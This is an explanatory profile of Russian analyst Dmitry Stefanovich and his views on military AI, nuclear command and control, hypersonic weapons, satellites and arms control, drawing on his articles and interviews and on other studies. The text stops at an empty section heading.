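# Dmitry Stefanovich on military AI, emerging technologies and arms control

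## Who is Dmitry Stefanovich, and where does he publish?

Dmitry Stefanovich is a Russian researcher who studies nuclear weapons, missiles and military space systems, and the use of AI and other new technologies in them. He is a research fellow at the Center for International Security in Moscow, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO RAN). He writes in Russian and English, mostly about arms control and how new weapons change the risk of nuclear war.

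Stefanovich graduated with honours in international relations from MEPhI, Moscow's nuclear university. His degree focused on international scientific and technological cooperation, according to his IMEMO staff profile, *Dmitry Stefanovich*, so he approaches technology as a weapons policy analyst, not an engineer. AI is only a small part of his work. PIR Center's *Stefanovich, Dmitry V*, the fullest biography, lists hypersonic weapons and the weaponization of space among his fields of expertise, while AI falls under "disruptive technologies", his term for new technologies that change what armed forces can do. He spent part of 2019 as a visiting fellow in the arms control and emerging technologies programme at IFSH, a peace and security research institute at the University of Hamburg, and published an article on AI and nuclear weapons that year.

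### The nuclear ideas behind his work

Most of his writing concerns strategic stability, a relationship between nuclear powers in which neither has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons.

Suppose two hostile countries, North and South, each keep 100 nuclear missiles in underground silos. North develops weapons accurate enough to destroy 95 of South's missiles in a surprise attack. Attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces and the systems that control them are called counterforce. North also builds interceptors that can probably shoot down the five remaining missiles. South has now lost its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. In a crisis, North has a reason to attack, and South, knowing this, has a reason to launch its missiles at the first alarm before it loses them, so a war could start even if neither government wants one.

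If South then moves 30 of its missiles onto submarines that North can't find, North no longer gains anything by striking first. South would fire those 30 missiles back, and North's interceptors can stop only a handful. South can also safely wait out a false alarm. The two are stable again, even though they dislike each other as much as before.

The submarines only help if an order can reach them. Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors and communications used to warn and direct nuclear forces. If North could blind South's radars and cut the link to its submarines, those 30 missiles might never be launched, so attacking the command system can have the same effect as attacking the missiles. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, Stefanovich (2025) names strikes on command systems, on the ground and in orbit, as the greatest threat where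 space and cyber weapons overlap.

People disagree over what "strategic stability" should cover. In *Стабильная стратегичность* (roughly, "Stable Strategicness"), a September 2026 article for the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, Stefanovich calls the narrow definitions, such as the absence of incentives for a first nuclear strike, the most elegant. He contrasts them with statements by the leaders of Russia's Defence Ministry, who have stretched the term to include international terrorism and information warfare. A 2023 American report that he quotes is broad in a different way, describing a balance in which neither side sees an urgent need or a real chance to use military force at the other's expense. On a panel with Stefanovich in February 2026, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan relayed the historian Ben Wilson's harsher view that people use the term to justify whatever weapons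 they favour.

Stefanovich concedes that two countries can be perfectly stable under this narrow definition and still fight each other below the nuclear threshold. He thinks disruptive technologies offer more and more possibilities at that level.

### His institutions and the Russian state

IMEMO is part of a state academy, and its senior people advise the government. Vladimir Baranovsky, a member of its board, sits on expert councils of the Foreign Ministry and the Security Council, according to Belgrade Forum's *Vladimir Baranovsky*. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov spoke at the June 2026 Primakov Readings, an international forum named, like the institute, after former prime minister Yevgeny Primakov. A photograph in Interfax's *Примаковские чтения* (2026) shows Peskov on the panel.

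The institute also has an arms-control tradition. Alexey Arbatov, who headed Stefanovich's centre when Anufriev (2024) interviewed him for *Past treaties have fulfilled their purpose*, has long argued that deterrence is not enough by itself. In *Nuclear Deterrence*, Arbatov (2019) wrote that deterrence can support international security only together with negotiations and agreements, and that without them it feeds an endless arms race. Stefanovich makes a similar case for arms control.

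In 2022, Stefanovich joined the Advisory Board of the PIR Center, a non-governmental Moscow think tank specialising in nuclear non-proliferation and arms control. The center has taken state money from Russia's Presidential Grants Fund for its anthology of three decades of Russian expert writing, *ПИР-Центр. Избранное* (2024).

Since 2024 he has also belonged to the Council for Foreign and Defense Policy (SVOP, from its Russian initials). The World Economic Forum's *Fyodor Lukyanov* describes it as one of Russia's oldest non-governmental organisations, though "non-governmental" needs some care here. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Fyodor Lukyanov*, Lukyanov chairs the council's presidium, edits *Russia in Global Affairs* and directs research at the Valdai Discussion Club. He therefore has a senior role at three of the places where Stefanovich is a member, an author or a speaker.

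Valdai is the closest of them to the Kremlin. It is a think tank and conference dating from 2004, and Vladimir Putin has met participants at every annual meeting, according to Wikipedia's *Valdai Discussion Club*. The foundation that runs it was set up by SVOP, the Higher School of Economics, the Foreign Ministry's university MGIMO, and the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a foreign-policy think tank that also lists Stefanovich as an expert. Officials use Valdai to set out policy. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov spoke at Valdai Discussion Club's *An Expert Discussion on Strategic Stability* (2024). He returned a year later and blamed the West for pushing strategic stability towards an abyss, according to TASS's *The West brings strategic stability to the brink of an abyss* (2025).

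None of his biographies lists a government post, and he presents the September 2026 article as his personal views. But the Russian Science Foundation, a state fund, paid for the research behind his 2025 article, and his views on the largest questions are close to the official Russian position. For instance, he supports the "security equation", Moscow's proposal to cover nuclear and non-nuclear, offensive and defensive strategic arms in the same negotiations.

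He departs from that line in smaller ways. Writing about Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, he remarked that he was "no fan of such designs". In the summer of 2026 he reported growing calls inside Russia to strike Ukraine's rear areas on NATO territory, and added that he personally hoped it would not come to that. His work contains no open criticism of the war itself, but this is weak evidence of what he thinks, because Russian law has punished "discrediting" the armed forces since March 2022.

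### Journals, newsletters and broadcasts

Stefanovich writes his longer pieces for specialists. *Мировое ракетное распространение* (Bogdanov and Stefanovich, 2022), on the worldwide spread of missiles, appeared in a Russian social science journal, and a 2020 paper on reconnaissance-strike systems appeared in the English-language *Nonproliferation Review*. He also writes for *Russia in Global Affairs*, which reaches a wider foreign-policy readership in Russian and English. He wrote two chapters, on nuclear arms control and on new conventional weapons, for the PIR Center's *Security Index Yearbook* of April 2024. His shorter commentary for RIAC includes a piece on military cooperation between Russia and China and several on the missiles that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty used to ban.

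Stefanovich co-founded Watfor (also spelled Vatfor), a project that covers international security and runs a Telegram channel with the punning subtitle "highway think tank". His own English-language newsletter, STRATDELA, covers "all things strategic and nuclear (as seen from Moscow)". By mid-2026 it had published 58 free issues in about three years, according to Reletter's *STRATDELA Newsletter*. The matching Telegram channel, *#STRATDELA*, had a small audience of 959 subscribers in June 2026.

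In *STRATDELA #44*, a typical issue, Stefanovich writes informal, knowledgeable notes of a line or two each on bombers, hypersonic missiles, missile defence, the arms industry and diplomacy, then recommends some reading and a rock album. AI comes up twice, once in a passage quoted from a NATO declaration and once in a note that the US agency in charge of nuclear warheads is adopting AI and 3D printing. His comment on the latter is "No surprises, this looks like a major trend."

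Russian media use him as an expert on nuclear news. The state news agency TASS reported his remarks at a Valdai discussion on strategic stability on 24 April 2024. He expected some arms race in the future, but one that would look "very insignificant" beside the peak of the Cold War, because the world now has far more actors and opportunities. He thought the United States probably could not repeat its role of the 1970s and 1980s, and that such a race would be a disaster for some countries. He also argued that arms control provides predictability, because a government that does not know what its opponent has will plan for the worst and build too much.

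This is easy to accept as a statement about size. The Cold War arsenals ran to tens of thousands of warheads, while New START, the last US-Russian nuclear treaty, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The reason he gave is weaker, because more actors can also mean more races. At the February 2026 panel, Matthew Bunn of Harvard said Washington expects China to have a thousand warheads by 2030 and will find it hard to limit its own forces while China's grow freely. Stefanovich sounded less relaxed by then, too. Two days before New START expired, he said that competition in quality was already under way and that competition in numbers could follow within about five years if nothing changed.

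Stefanovich has twice been a guest on a long interview programme on the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, in August 2025 and on 3 November 2026 (*Дмитрий Стефанович*). In the first interview, he said that Europeans were not planning aggression against Russia and were horrified by the state of their own arsenals. In the second, excerpted by the station in *Эксперт РАН рассказал о стремлении властей США «укрепить ядерное сдерживание»*, he discussed American interest in shorter-range nuclear weapons. He first gave the American reasoning, that such weapons let Washington answer a limited nuclear strike in kind and so deter it. He then explained why people in Russia or China, who feel targeted, see this interest as preparation for a limited nuclear war.

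He also gives short comments to the press. On 16 November 2026, three days before a planned meeting of Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, he told the news site Lenta.ru that neither Russia nor China was interested in three-way talks on strategic arms. He said Beijing considers them premature while Russia and the United States have larger arsenals, and Moscow cares more about the remaining nuclear powers. The state broadcaster RT carried the comment in *Эксперт Стефанович* (2026). He also gives interviews in English. *Nuclear Doctrine Is Not the Holy Bible* (2026), a podcast episode from the Foreign Ministry's university, MGIMO, covered topics from hypersonic weapons to commercial satellites.

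### Meetings with foreign experts

Stefanovich has taken part in numerous Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different states, and in Track 1.5 talks, which officials also join, according to several biographies, including *Dmitry Stefanovich* from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The biographies don't list dates, subjects or participants, which is normal for talks that depend on privacy.

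PIR Center's *Dmitry Stefanovich* lists him in the first team of the P5 Young Professionals Network in 2022–2023. The P5 are the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). Since 2023 he has belonged to the N5 Expert Level Track. He was a consultant for a tabletop exercise on hypersonic weapons at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, and lead speaker in a session on hypersonic weapons at the Missile Dialogue Initiative of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. IMEMO gives no date for either role.

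The European Leadership Network's biography, *Dmitry Stefanovich*, also lists events at King's College London, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the Pugwash movement of scientists and the upper house of Russia's parliament, again without dates or topics. The two events on hypersonics fit his reputation as a missile specialist. These biographies don't link him to any particular meeting on military AI.

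The best-documented exchange was a public event on 3 February 2026, where the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and the Oppenheimer Project brought together three American and three Russian experts to discuss the end of New START. The recording appeared as the Stimson Center's *Trialogue Live*. IMEMO's director, Feodor Voitolovsky, explained Moscow's offer to keep the treaty's limits for another year. Asked when the offer would lapse, he called himself "just an irresponsible academic" and referred the question to Putin.

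The moderator introduced Stefanovich as the group's "great technical expert" and asked which technology worried Russia most: missile defence, AI or long-range conventional weapons. He answered that it was the combination of the three, and described what he sometimes calls a "boogeyman scenario", which is the story of North and South with real countries. In this scenario, the United States and its allies first destroy a large part of Russia's strategic targets with conventional and tactical nuclear weapons. American strategic nuclear forces then hit what remains, and missile defences, some of them in space, intercept whatever Russia launches in return. AI ties all these systems together to "make everything work seamlessly".

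Stefanovich said he had thought of this as far off until he found Americans who wanted to build such a system. He said it would be dangerous even if it did not work, because people in Washington "might believe that they are capable of a successful first strike".

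## What does he think AI changes in nuclear forces?

In the scenario Stefanovich described in February 2026, AI helps the attacker. His 2019 article for RIAC instead looked mostly at what AI was doing, or might soon do, inside Russia's own nuclear forces. He wrote it after a workshop in Colombo that February, then expanded it into a chapter for Topychkanov's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

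### Decision support and onboard AI

He insists on separating two kinds of military AI. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and suggests options to a commander, who decides. Onboard AI is built into a weapon and guides it or recognises targets.

If a radar picked up twenty objects over the Arctic, decision-support software might show the duty officer that they are probably missiles, that they came from one submarine, and which bases they will hit. Onboard AI would run inside one of those missiles, comparing the ground below with stored images to find its target.

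Stefanovich separates AI that advises officers from AI that guides weapons because the two have different safeguards against mistakes. An officer can, at least in principle, question a system's suggestion before acting on it, but nobody can check a missile's decisions in flight. A false warning could still do more damage, because it could mislead everyone above the duty officer, while a missile's error loses only that missile. In 2025 he added that the two kinds can overlap, especially in drone swarms.

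Stefanovich uses a broad definition of AI, taken from an online encyclopaedia of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the country's land-based intercontinental missiles. It covers anything that imitates human perception and reasoning in warfare, including "expert systems", which apply a stored body of knowledge to a problem and explain how they reached the answer. Engineers were building expert systems decades before today's machine learning, so when he writes that Russia's nuclear forces use AI, he may mean software that few people in 2026 would call AI. Zysk (2023), in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, notes that Russians distinguish "automation", which Soviet weapons already had, from "intellectualization", meaning machine learning and systems that adapt. Russia has made more progress with automation.

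### What Russia had, and what it only hoped for

In his 2019 article, Stefanovich wrote that elements of AI already supported decisions about strategic nuclear forces, and that AI was already a reality in missile guidance and interceptors. His chapter for Topychkanov added underwater drones. He doesn't name any decision-support program in service or say when one entered service.

His detailed examples come from two published papers, both describing systems that are far from being used. In 2015, researchers proposed a mathematical model for automating supplies to units that carry intercontinental missiles on trucks. These units survive by moving and hiding, but they need fuel and spare parts, and an enemy can jam their radios. The researchers estimated that their system would keep communications steadier under jamming and reduce how much information the units had to send.

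In 2018 another group built a neural network that weighted diagnostic signs to predict how much longer the components of a missile system would last. The group ran its full-scale experiment on air-conditioning equipment. Stefanovich reports this but still expects such tools to be very effective, because the Rocket Forces keep old missiles in service and repeatedly extend their lives. That seems optimistic, because missiles sit in their tubes for decades and probably provide far fewer failures to train a network on than air conditioners, which run for months and break down often.

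The other uses he lists are planned or possible. In early warning, AI would estimate an attack's size, source and likely damage, as well as the attacker's probable intentions, and help prepare a response. During retaliation, it would help move forces out of the path of incoming warheads and revise the strike plan as new data arrived.

He thought image recognition was the most promising use of AI in onboard systems and targeting. Software could identify a target's type, exact position and weak points, and planners could then decide how many warheads to assign to it. AI could also make decoys behave like real warheads and make real warheads change course at random.

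He infers a role for AI in the Avangard, a hypersonic glider, from physics. Hot plasma builds up around the glider and interferes with signals, so it has to steer itself. The research he cites is on tactical cruise missiles, and self-learning ones are expected in 2050, according to his source's headline.

Poseidon is an underwater drone that can carry a very large nuclear warhead. It needs autonomy because signals may not reach it underwater, or may give away its position. Stefanovich suggested that it could also gather information or lay mines precisely, and thought AI "very dangerous" in any of these roles if the drones got out of control or clashed with an adversary's. In 2020 he expected Poseidon to enter service relatively soon. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer still wrote about its deployment in the future tense in SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear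 Escalation Risk* (2025).

Outside studies support his account of Russia's aims better than his claims about what it already has. Zysk lists command and control, nuclear weapons and early warning among Russia's priorities for military AI. But she doubts that Russia can adopt it broadly in the short or medium term, because of corruption, bureaucracy, the loss of skilled people and restricted access to foreign technology. Puranen and Kukkola (2025) report in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* that the government made AI a priority of its arms programme for 2027–2033, and that the Defence Ministry adopted a concept for using it in 2022. They also warn that Russian military-scientific debates don't fully match how the ministry prepares for war. The same caution applies to the logistics and air-conditioning papers, since a published model is weak evidence that anyone bought it.

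### An officer with only the machine's word

Stefanovich worries that officers would still assess the situation and order a launch, but might base their views solely on a machine's conclusions. He seems to find this more threatening than automated launch, though his wording leaves some doubt. He adds that this reliance would make attacks on information systems more serious, because an intruder who corrupted the data would also distort the officers' judgement.

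In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, fears that a future officer in Petrov's position would be less likely to suspect an error. If software had already merged the satellite and radar data into a single verdict, such as "attack, 97 per cent", the officer could still call it a false alarm, but he could check it only against data that the same software had processed.

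There is experimental evidence for this worry, though not from nuclear forces. Horowitz cites work by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some people a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. People without the aid did better than those with it, who missed events it failed to flag and followed its bad advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. This is arguably worse than the situation Stefanovich described, because his officers have only the machine's data to go on.

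In SIPRI's study, Chernavskikh and Palayer reach nearly the same conclusion as he does, arguing that AI raises nuclear risk more by undermining the conditions people need to exercise judgement than by removing people. Even an operator who fully understands a system may not have time to check its output. They see more danger where forces can launch within minutes, as in Russia and the United States, than in China or India, which usually store warheads separately from launchers.

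Russian specialists seem to favour the arrangement that Stefanovich warned about. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) quotes experts at a Defence Ministry research centre who wanted AI to analyse the military situation for decisions on nuclear use, "leaving the final decision-making power to the relevant officials". She doesn't say whether such a system is operating. Stefanovich's objection still applies, because he assumed that an official would make the final decision.

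Horowitz also gives reasons to worry less. Militaries want their weapons to work, so they have strong incentives to test software and to train operators not to rely on it too much. Tired people also make mistakes, and software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Officers who trusted good software too little could miss its evidence that an alarm was false. He expects overconfidence to be worst when a technology is new and to fade as users gain experience. But nuclear warning offers very little experience to learn from, and he notes that developers would have to train such software on simulated attacks because there is no large record of real ones.

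### Perimeter

Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, is a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack kills the leadership. People disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, according to Horowitz, the system notifies the General Staff if it detects a nuclear attack, then waits for an answer. If no answer comes, it passes launch authority to local commanders and fires communication rockets, which transmit the launch order. None of this needs machine learning, and Zysk classes Perimeter as automation.

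Stefanovich says that a person always remains in the chain, and that Perimeter is better understood as one more channel for commanding nuclear forces than as a doomsday machine. But he also says that a fully automated retaliatory strike is technologically feasible, and that giving machines launch authority in advance could return to the agenda if strategic stability worsened quickly. In the chapter for Topychkanov he went a little further, writing that elements of an automated launch process "may be in place already", though he didn't say which ones.

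His example of a trigger is the arrival of American intermediate-range missiles in Europe. These would take only minutes to reach Russian command posts, so a government that feared them could strike first, launch at the first alarm, or arrange for retaliation to happen without its involvement. The retired general Viktor Esin predicted the first of these in the interview that Stefanovich cites. The third could make leaders less hasty, because if they know that retaliation is certain, they can wait out a false alarm. But a fully automated system might mistake a false detection and a broken communications line for a real attack that had destroyed the government, and there would be no one like Petrov to notice the error.

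By autumn 2025 he was describing Russia's proposed moratorium on such missiles as a failure. Neither of his 2025 accounts of AI mentions Perimeter.

### The same software, pointed two ways

PIR Center's autumn 2025 chapter *Nuclear Weapons* contains the fullest version of his later view. He argues that AI stabilises deterrence when it improves nuclear command and control, because an attacker can then no longer hope to prevent retaliation. It also stabilises deterrence by making early warning more reliable. In his view, AI destabilises deterrence when it improves targeting for counterforce attacks, including "left-of-launch" missile defence (disabling missiles before they take off), or when it helps ordinary missile defences tell real warheads from decoys.

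In 2019 he was more optimistic. He expected AI to make Russian weapons more accurate, more likely to survive and harder to intercept, and thought this would help strategic stability, which Russia's Foreign Ministry sees as resting on assured retaliation. But he warned that others would see these improvements as a threat. The decoy-spotting software of 2025 would counter the kind of smart decoys he listed in 2019.

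A single advance in image recognition can have both effects. In the example of North and South, South now carries its nuclear missiles on 40 trucks, which from above look much like 10,000 ordinary trucks. North has 60 precise conventional missiles, and software that spots every real launcher but also wrongly flags one ordinary truck in 100. North therefore has 140 possible targets, of which 100 are ordinary trucks. If it fires at 60 of them, it destroys about 17 launchers, and 23 survive to retaliate.

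If the software improves so that it wrongly flags only one lorry in 10,000, North has 41 suspect lorries and enough missiles to strike them all, so South loses its second-strike capability.

But South can use the same advance in its warning satellites. Suppose they detect 1,000 flashes a year that resemble missile launches, such as fires or sunlight on clouds. If the advance cuts their error rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000, South goes from ten false alarms a year to one a decade, and its leaders have far less reason to panic.

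South can't tell from outside which job North's software is doing, so it will probably assume the worst. This fits what Stefanovich wrote earlier in 2025, that the perceived scale of a threat is crucial to whether a technology stabilises or destabilises. In the PIR Center chapter he concludes that the destabilising effects are more likely unless the major powers communicate properly. He doesn't really argue for this, but one decent argument is that better warning mainly reassures the country that has it, while better targeting frightens everyone else.

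### How vulnerable are the missiles?

The example makes North's attack look easier than it would be, because the targets don't move. As Horowitz points out, an attacker has to find all the mobile launchers at once, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they move. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour travels ten kilometres during a missile's 15-minute flight. Submarines are even harder targets, because tracking them would take a huge number of sensors, along with better batteries and electronics, and communicating underwater is difficult.

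In SIPRI's study, Chernavskikh and Palayer agree that key parts of the second-strike capabilities of technologically advanced nuclear powers will probably survive in the near term. They see more danger for smaller and less varied arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. This counts against Stefanovich's February 2026 scenario as a forecast, since Russia has one of the two largest arsenals, spread over land, sea and air. Their assessment is less reassuring over the long run, and Horowitz accepts that the risk grows if AI and the technologies around it advance faster than most experts assume.

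Even if a disarming strike is impossible, Stefanovich worries that Washington might believe it can carry one out. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its own second-strike capability, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A state that expects to lose its missiles or its leaders in the first minutes has more reason to hand decisions to machines.

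This is close to the logic of Stefanovich's remark about Perimeter, and it connects two risks that he mostly treats separately. Better American targeting could lower Moscow's confidence and so push it towards automated retaliation. In that case, an AI advance in one country would raise the risk of an accident in another, even if nobody used it to attack.

Russia doesn't fit Horowitz's theory well. Its large arsenal should make it confident, and therefore cautious, yet it has pursued Poseidon and talked about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz suggests, plausibly, that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because it sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's, and that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may prefer machines. He also says there isn't yet enough evidence to settle how AI affects strategic stability.

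SIPRI's study adds a danger missing from Stefanovich's short list of effects. AI can raise nuclear risk even when it isn't used in nuclear weapons systems, because conventional and nuclear forces often share satellites, missiles and command networks. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite that serves both could look like an attack on the nuclear deterrent. Chernavskikh and Palayer also point to Ukraine's use of AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar.

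### Making the weapons

On 23 September 2026 Stefanovich told the Russian state news agency Sputnik that AI could greatly simplify the making of nuclear weapons and all other weapons of mass destruction. He pointed to reports by the American AI company Anthropic, which he said often describe non-state groups, and sometimes state ones, using AI to develop or improve weapons, missiles and drones. He added that AI can't replace scientific and engineering research or testing, but can make the process more efficient.

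His evidence is narrower than the claim. Missiles and drones can deliver weapons of mass destruction, but helping someone improve a drone is very different from helping them build a bomb. He had been more specific about nuclear weapons in the PIR Center chapter, where he wrote that new technologies might help with their design, 3D printing might produce some of the parts, and simulations might reduce the need for live tests. None of this supplies enriched uranium or plutonium, which is usually the hardest part of a first bomb to get. He also wrote there that the spread of long-range conventional weapons worried him more.

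## How does he weigh AI against hypersonic, space and conventional weapons?

Stefanovich sees AI mainly as a way to make other weapons work better. A missile can destroy a radar without AI, but AI needs a missile, a drone or some other means to carry out the attack. How much AI worries him therefore depends on the weapons and satellites it is used with.

### Support, combat and universal technologies

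In his 2025 article, Stefanovich divided disruptive technologies into three classes. Support technologies, such as satellites and the supercomputers that model ageing warheads, help armed forces plan, watch and communicate. Combat technologies, such as new engines for hypersonic missiles, go into the weapons themselves. Universal technologies can do both, and he includes machine learning and AI for logistics among them, along with heat-resistant materials and new propellants.

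The classes overlap considerably. Satellites, for example, can be support technology used to photograph missile bases or weapons able to disable other satellites. He also expects the universal class to produce lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action and clearly belong in the combat class. The classification is more useful for showing how many places AI can be used than for deciding what states should restrict.

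He argues more broadly that no disruptive technology is stabilising or destabilising in itself. Its effect depends on how countries use it and how their opponents respond. For example, the United States built missile defences, Russia developed new nuclear delivery systems to get past them, and the United States then used those systems to justify its own nuclear programme.

He doesn't apply this principle very evenly. In the same article he warns that new technologies may be "extremely destabilizing" because Washington wants to preserve Western advantages, but says Russia's hypersonic weapons have so far had "more of a stabilizing effect".

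### Hypersonic weapons

Hypersonic weapons fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound for much of their flight. They usually take longer to arrive than ballistic missiles, as Stefanovich points out in PIR Center's *Chapter 5. Assessing Development of New Types of Conventional Weapons* (2024). Their advantage is that they fly low and can manoeuvre.

A ground radar can't detect objects below the horizon. It could detect a ballistic warhead 1,000 kilometres up from about 3,700 kilometres away, but a glider 50 kilometres up from only about 800. At three kilometres a second, the glider would arrive four and a half minutes after the radar detected it. Satellites might have detected the launch much earlier, but nobody could be sure where the glider was heading.

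Putting nuclear warheads on hypersonic gliders can make a nuclear war less likely. A country that fears its opponent's missile defences can be confident that even a few gliders that survive a first strike would get through, so the opponent has less reason to strike first. Stefanovich thinks countries with such reliable weapons might even accept smaller arsenals.

But the same weapons can threaten an opponent's missiles and command posts. Many of them can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a government under attack might not know which was coming. In his 2024 chapter for the PIR Center, he warned that this could lead states to plan on launching early, or even first, with very little information. He added that people tend to overestimate their opponents and underestimate themselves, so leaders might launch because they fear a disarming strike that their enemy couldn't carry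 out.

Trinkunas and Lin (2026) write about emerging technologies in general, but their argument counts against his view that Russia's hypersonic weapons have been stabilising. They argue that weapons able to do what once took a nuclear warhead give states a reason to strike first, and that emerging technologies also undermine rational decisions in a crisis. They allow that an adversary might use the same technologies to restore the balance, but say it isn't yet clear how. Giboi (2026), in *Canada's Hyper-fixation on Hypersonic Technology*, describes a more specific fear, that Moscow could use hypersonic weapons for aggression rather than retaliation, striking American soil to stop Washington responding to a conventional attack in Europe.

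Stefanovich's claim is strongest for the Avangard, the glider that carries only nuclear warheads. Even there the benefit is modest, because American defences can't stop most of Russia's ordinary missiles either. For now, the Avangard is insurance in case those defences improve.

His claim is much weaker for Russia's shorter-range hypersonic missiles. In 2024 he wrote that the Kinzhal and Zircon give Russia a strategic option before a war turns nuclear, which he regards as a way to delay nuclear use. A NATO Defense College paper similarly describes Russian hopes that precise conventional weapons could take over wartime tasks from strategic nuclear ones. Such weapons might delay nuclear use, but they also make an attack on an important target easier to order.

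The hardest case for him is the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that he also counts as hypersonic. Russia fired one with a conventional payload at a Ukrainian missile factory in November 2024, then prepared to deploy the missile in Belarus. In *Strategic Review 2025*, to which Stefanovich contributed, Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues (2026) warn that if Russia and the United States both deploy intermediate-range missiles in Europe, they will bring back the pre-1987 danger of strikes on leaders and instant nuclear escalation.

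He was at least discussing these risks again by March 2026. The topic list for his podcast interview that month, *Nuclear Doctrine Is Not the Holy Bible*, pairs hypersonic weapons with ambiguity, short decision times and miscalculation.

### Satellites

Satellites can help a government both detect and plan an attack. A truck carrying a nuclear missile at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 240 kilometres between satellite passes six hours apart, but only ten kilometres between passes 15 minutes apart. Large constellations make frequent passes possible, and AI can search the images faster than people. Stefanovich also worries that operators could adjust satellites' orbits to watch one area continuously for a long, though limited, time.

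As satellites become more useful, an enemy has more reason to attack them. Interceptors can destroy them, while jamming, lasers or cyberattacks can disable them temporarily. Stefanovich describes a cycle in which one country's lead in satellites prompts another to build anti-satellite weapons. The first country then launches larger constellations that are harder to destroy, which makes the second country's nuclear forces look more exposed and may push it towards riskier plans.

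He sees some hope that the great powers might agree to leave certain satellites alone, since they depend on satellites the most, except perhaps in a direct conflict. In such a conflict, he says, space would be far from the main concern. This seems too dismissive, because a country could mistake an attack on its satellites for the start of a nuclear attack.

### What conventional weapons can hit

Strategic non-nuclear weapons are conventional weapons able to perform tasks once reserved for nuclear ones, such as disabling bomber bases. Stefanovich sorts their possible targets into three categories:

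1. Nuclear forces and their command systems, along with missile defences, early-warning systems and the sensors that track objects in space.
2. The forces that protect or support them, such as warships and the air defences around missile and bomber bases.
3. Infrastructure that serves both soldiers and civilians, such as ports, bridges, tunnels, factories and power plants.

Each category contains soft and hard targets. Almost any weapon can damage a soft target, such as a radar or a parked bomber, but damaging a hard one, such as a missile silo, takes more power, accuracy and penetration. In 2024 he thought conventional weapons mainly threatened soft targets, at least until countries deployed large numbers of hypersonic or conventionally armed ballistic missiles.

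His third category is very broad. Air forces bombed factories and bridges long before precision missiles existed, so damage to these targets is weak evidence of whether a country could lose its second-strike capability. Attacks on the first two categories are much better evidence.

He also argues that conventional weapons add to nuclear ones instead of replacing them. They give a government more small steps between peace and nuclear war, which could make the last step feel easier. They also give a role to countries without nuclear weapons. He points to South Korea's large missile arsenal, and to Poland and Japan, which are buying long-range American missiles.

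### The disarming strike, step by step

Stefanovich had already set out his "boogeyman scenario" in the 2024 chapter. That version opens with a purely conventional attack on Russia's leaders, nuclear forces and supporting infrastructure. Each target that conventional weapons destroy frees a US nuclear warhead for use elsewhere. The February 2026 version adds tactical nuclear weapons to the opening attack. This may be more realistic for hard targets, but the attacker can no longer do most of the damage without crossing the nuclear threshold.

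AI matters most at this stage, because the attacker has to find the targets before it can hit them. In their chapter of *Strategic Review 2025*, Natalia Romashkina and Stefanovich say that real-time reconnaissance and targeting may be the greatest threat from AI at the strategic level. But they add that the attacker would also need weapons that could quickly reach the most remote areas where Russia keeps its missiles, submarines and bombers. Drones released close to their targets are one way to do this.

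American nuclear weapons would then hit the silos, bunkers and launchers that survived. AI could compare images from before and after the first attack and suggest which targets still needed a warhead.

Finally, missile defences would target whatever Russia managed to launch. AI could help distinguish real warheads from decoys and assign interceptors to the warheads. In Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, AI would also coordinate the sensors and launchers.

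This last step is very hard with today's defences. Russia has about 1,800 deployed strategic warheads, after subtracting stored, non-strategic and retired warheads from the total in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). If the conventional attack destroyed half of them and the nuclear strikes destroyed 90 per cent of the rest, Russia would still have 90 warheads.

Alexander Ermakov, writing in the same volume as Stefanovich, says the United States has close to 60 interceptors in Alaska. Under a 1990s plan, 20 interceptors were to stop five warheads without decoys, or four interceptors per warhead. At that rate, 60 would stop 15 warheads and the other 75 would get through. For the interceptors to stop every remaining warhead, the first two steps would have to destroy more than 99 per cent of the deployed force, including submarines at sea. Decoys would make this even harder.

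Golden Dome could eventually change these numbers, but Ermakov writes that stopping several missiles launched together from one area would take thousands of satellites, which would constantly need replacing. Lockheed Martin hopes to test an interceptor in space in 2028.

Russia also wouldn't have to wait for the second step. Its published doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack that threatens its ability to retaliate, so a long conventional campaign against its nuclear forces would give it time and a reason to launch. Washington could still make the misjudgement he fears.

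### Lessons from Ukraine and Iran

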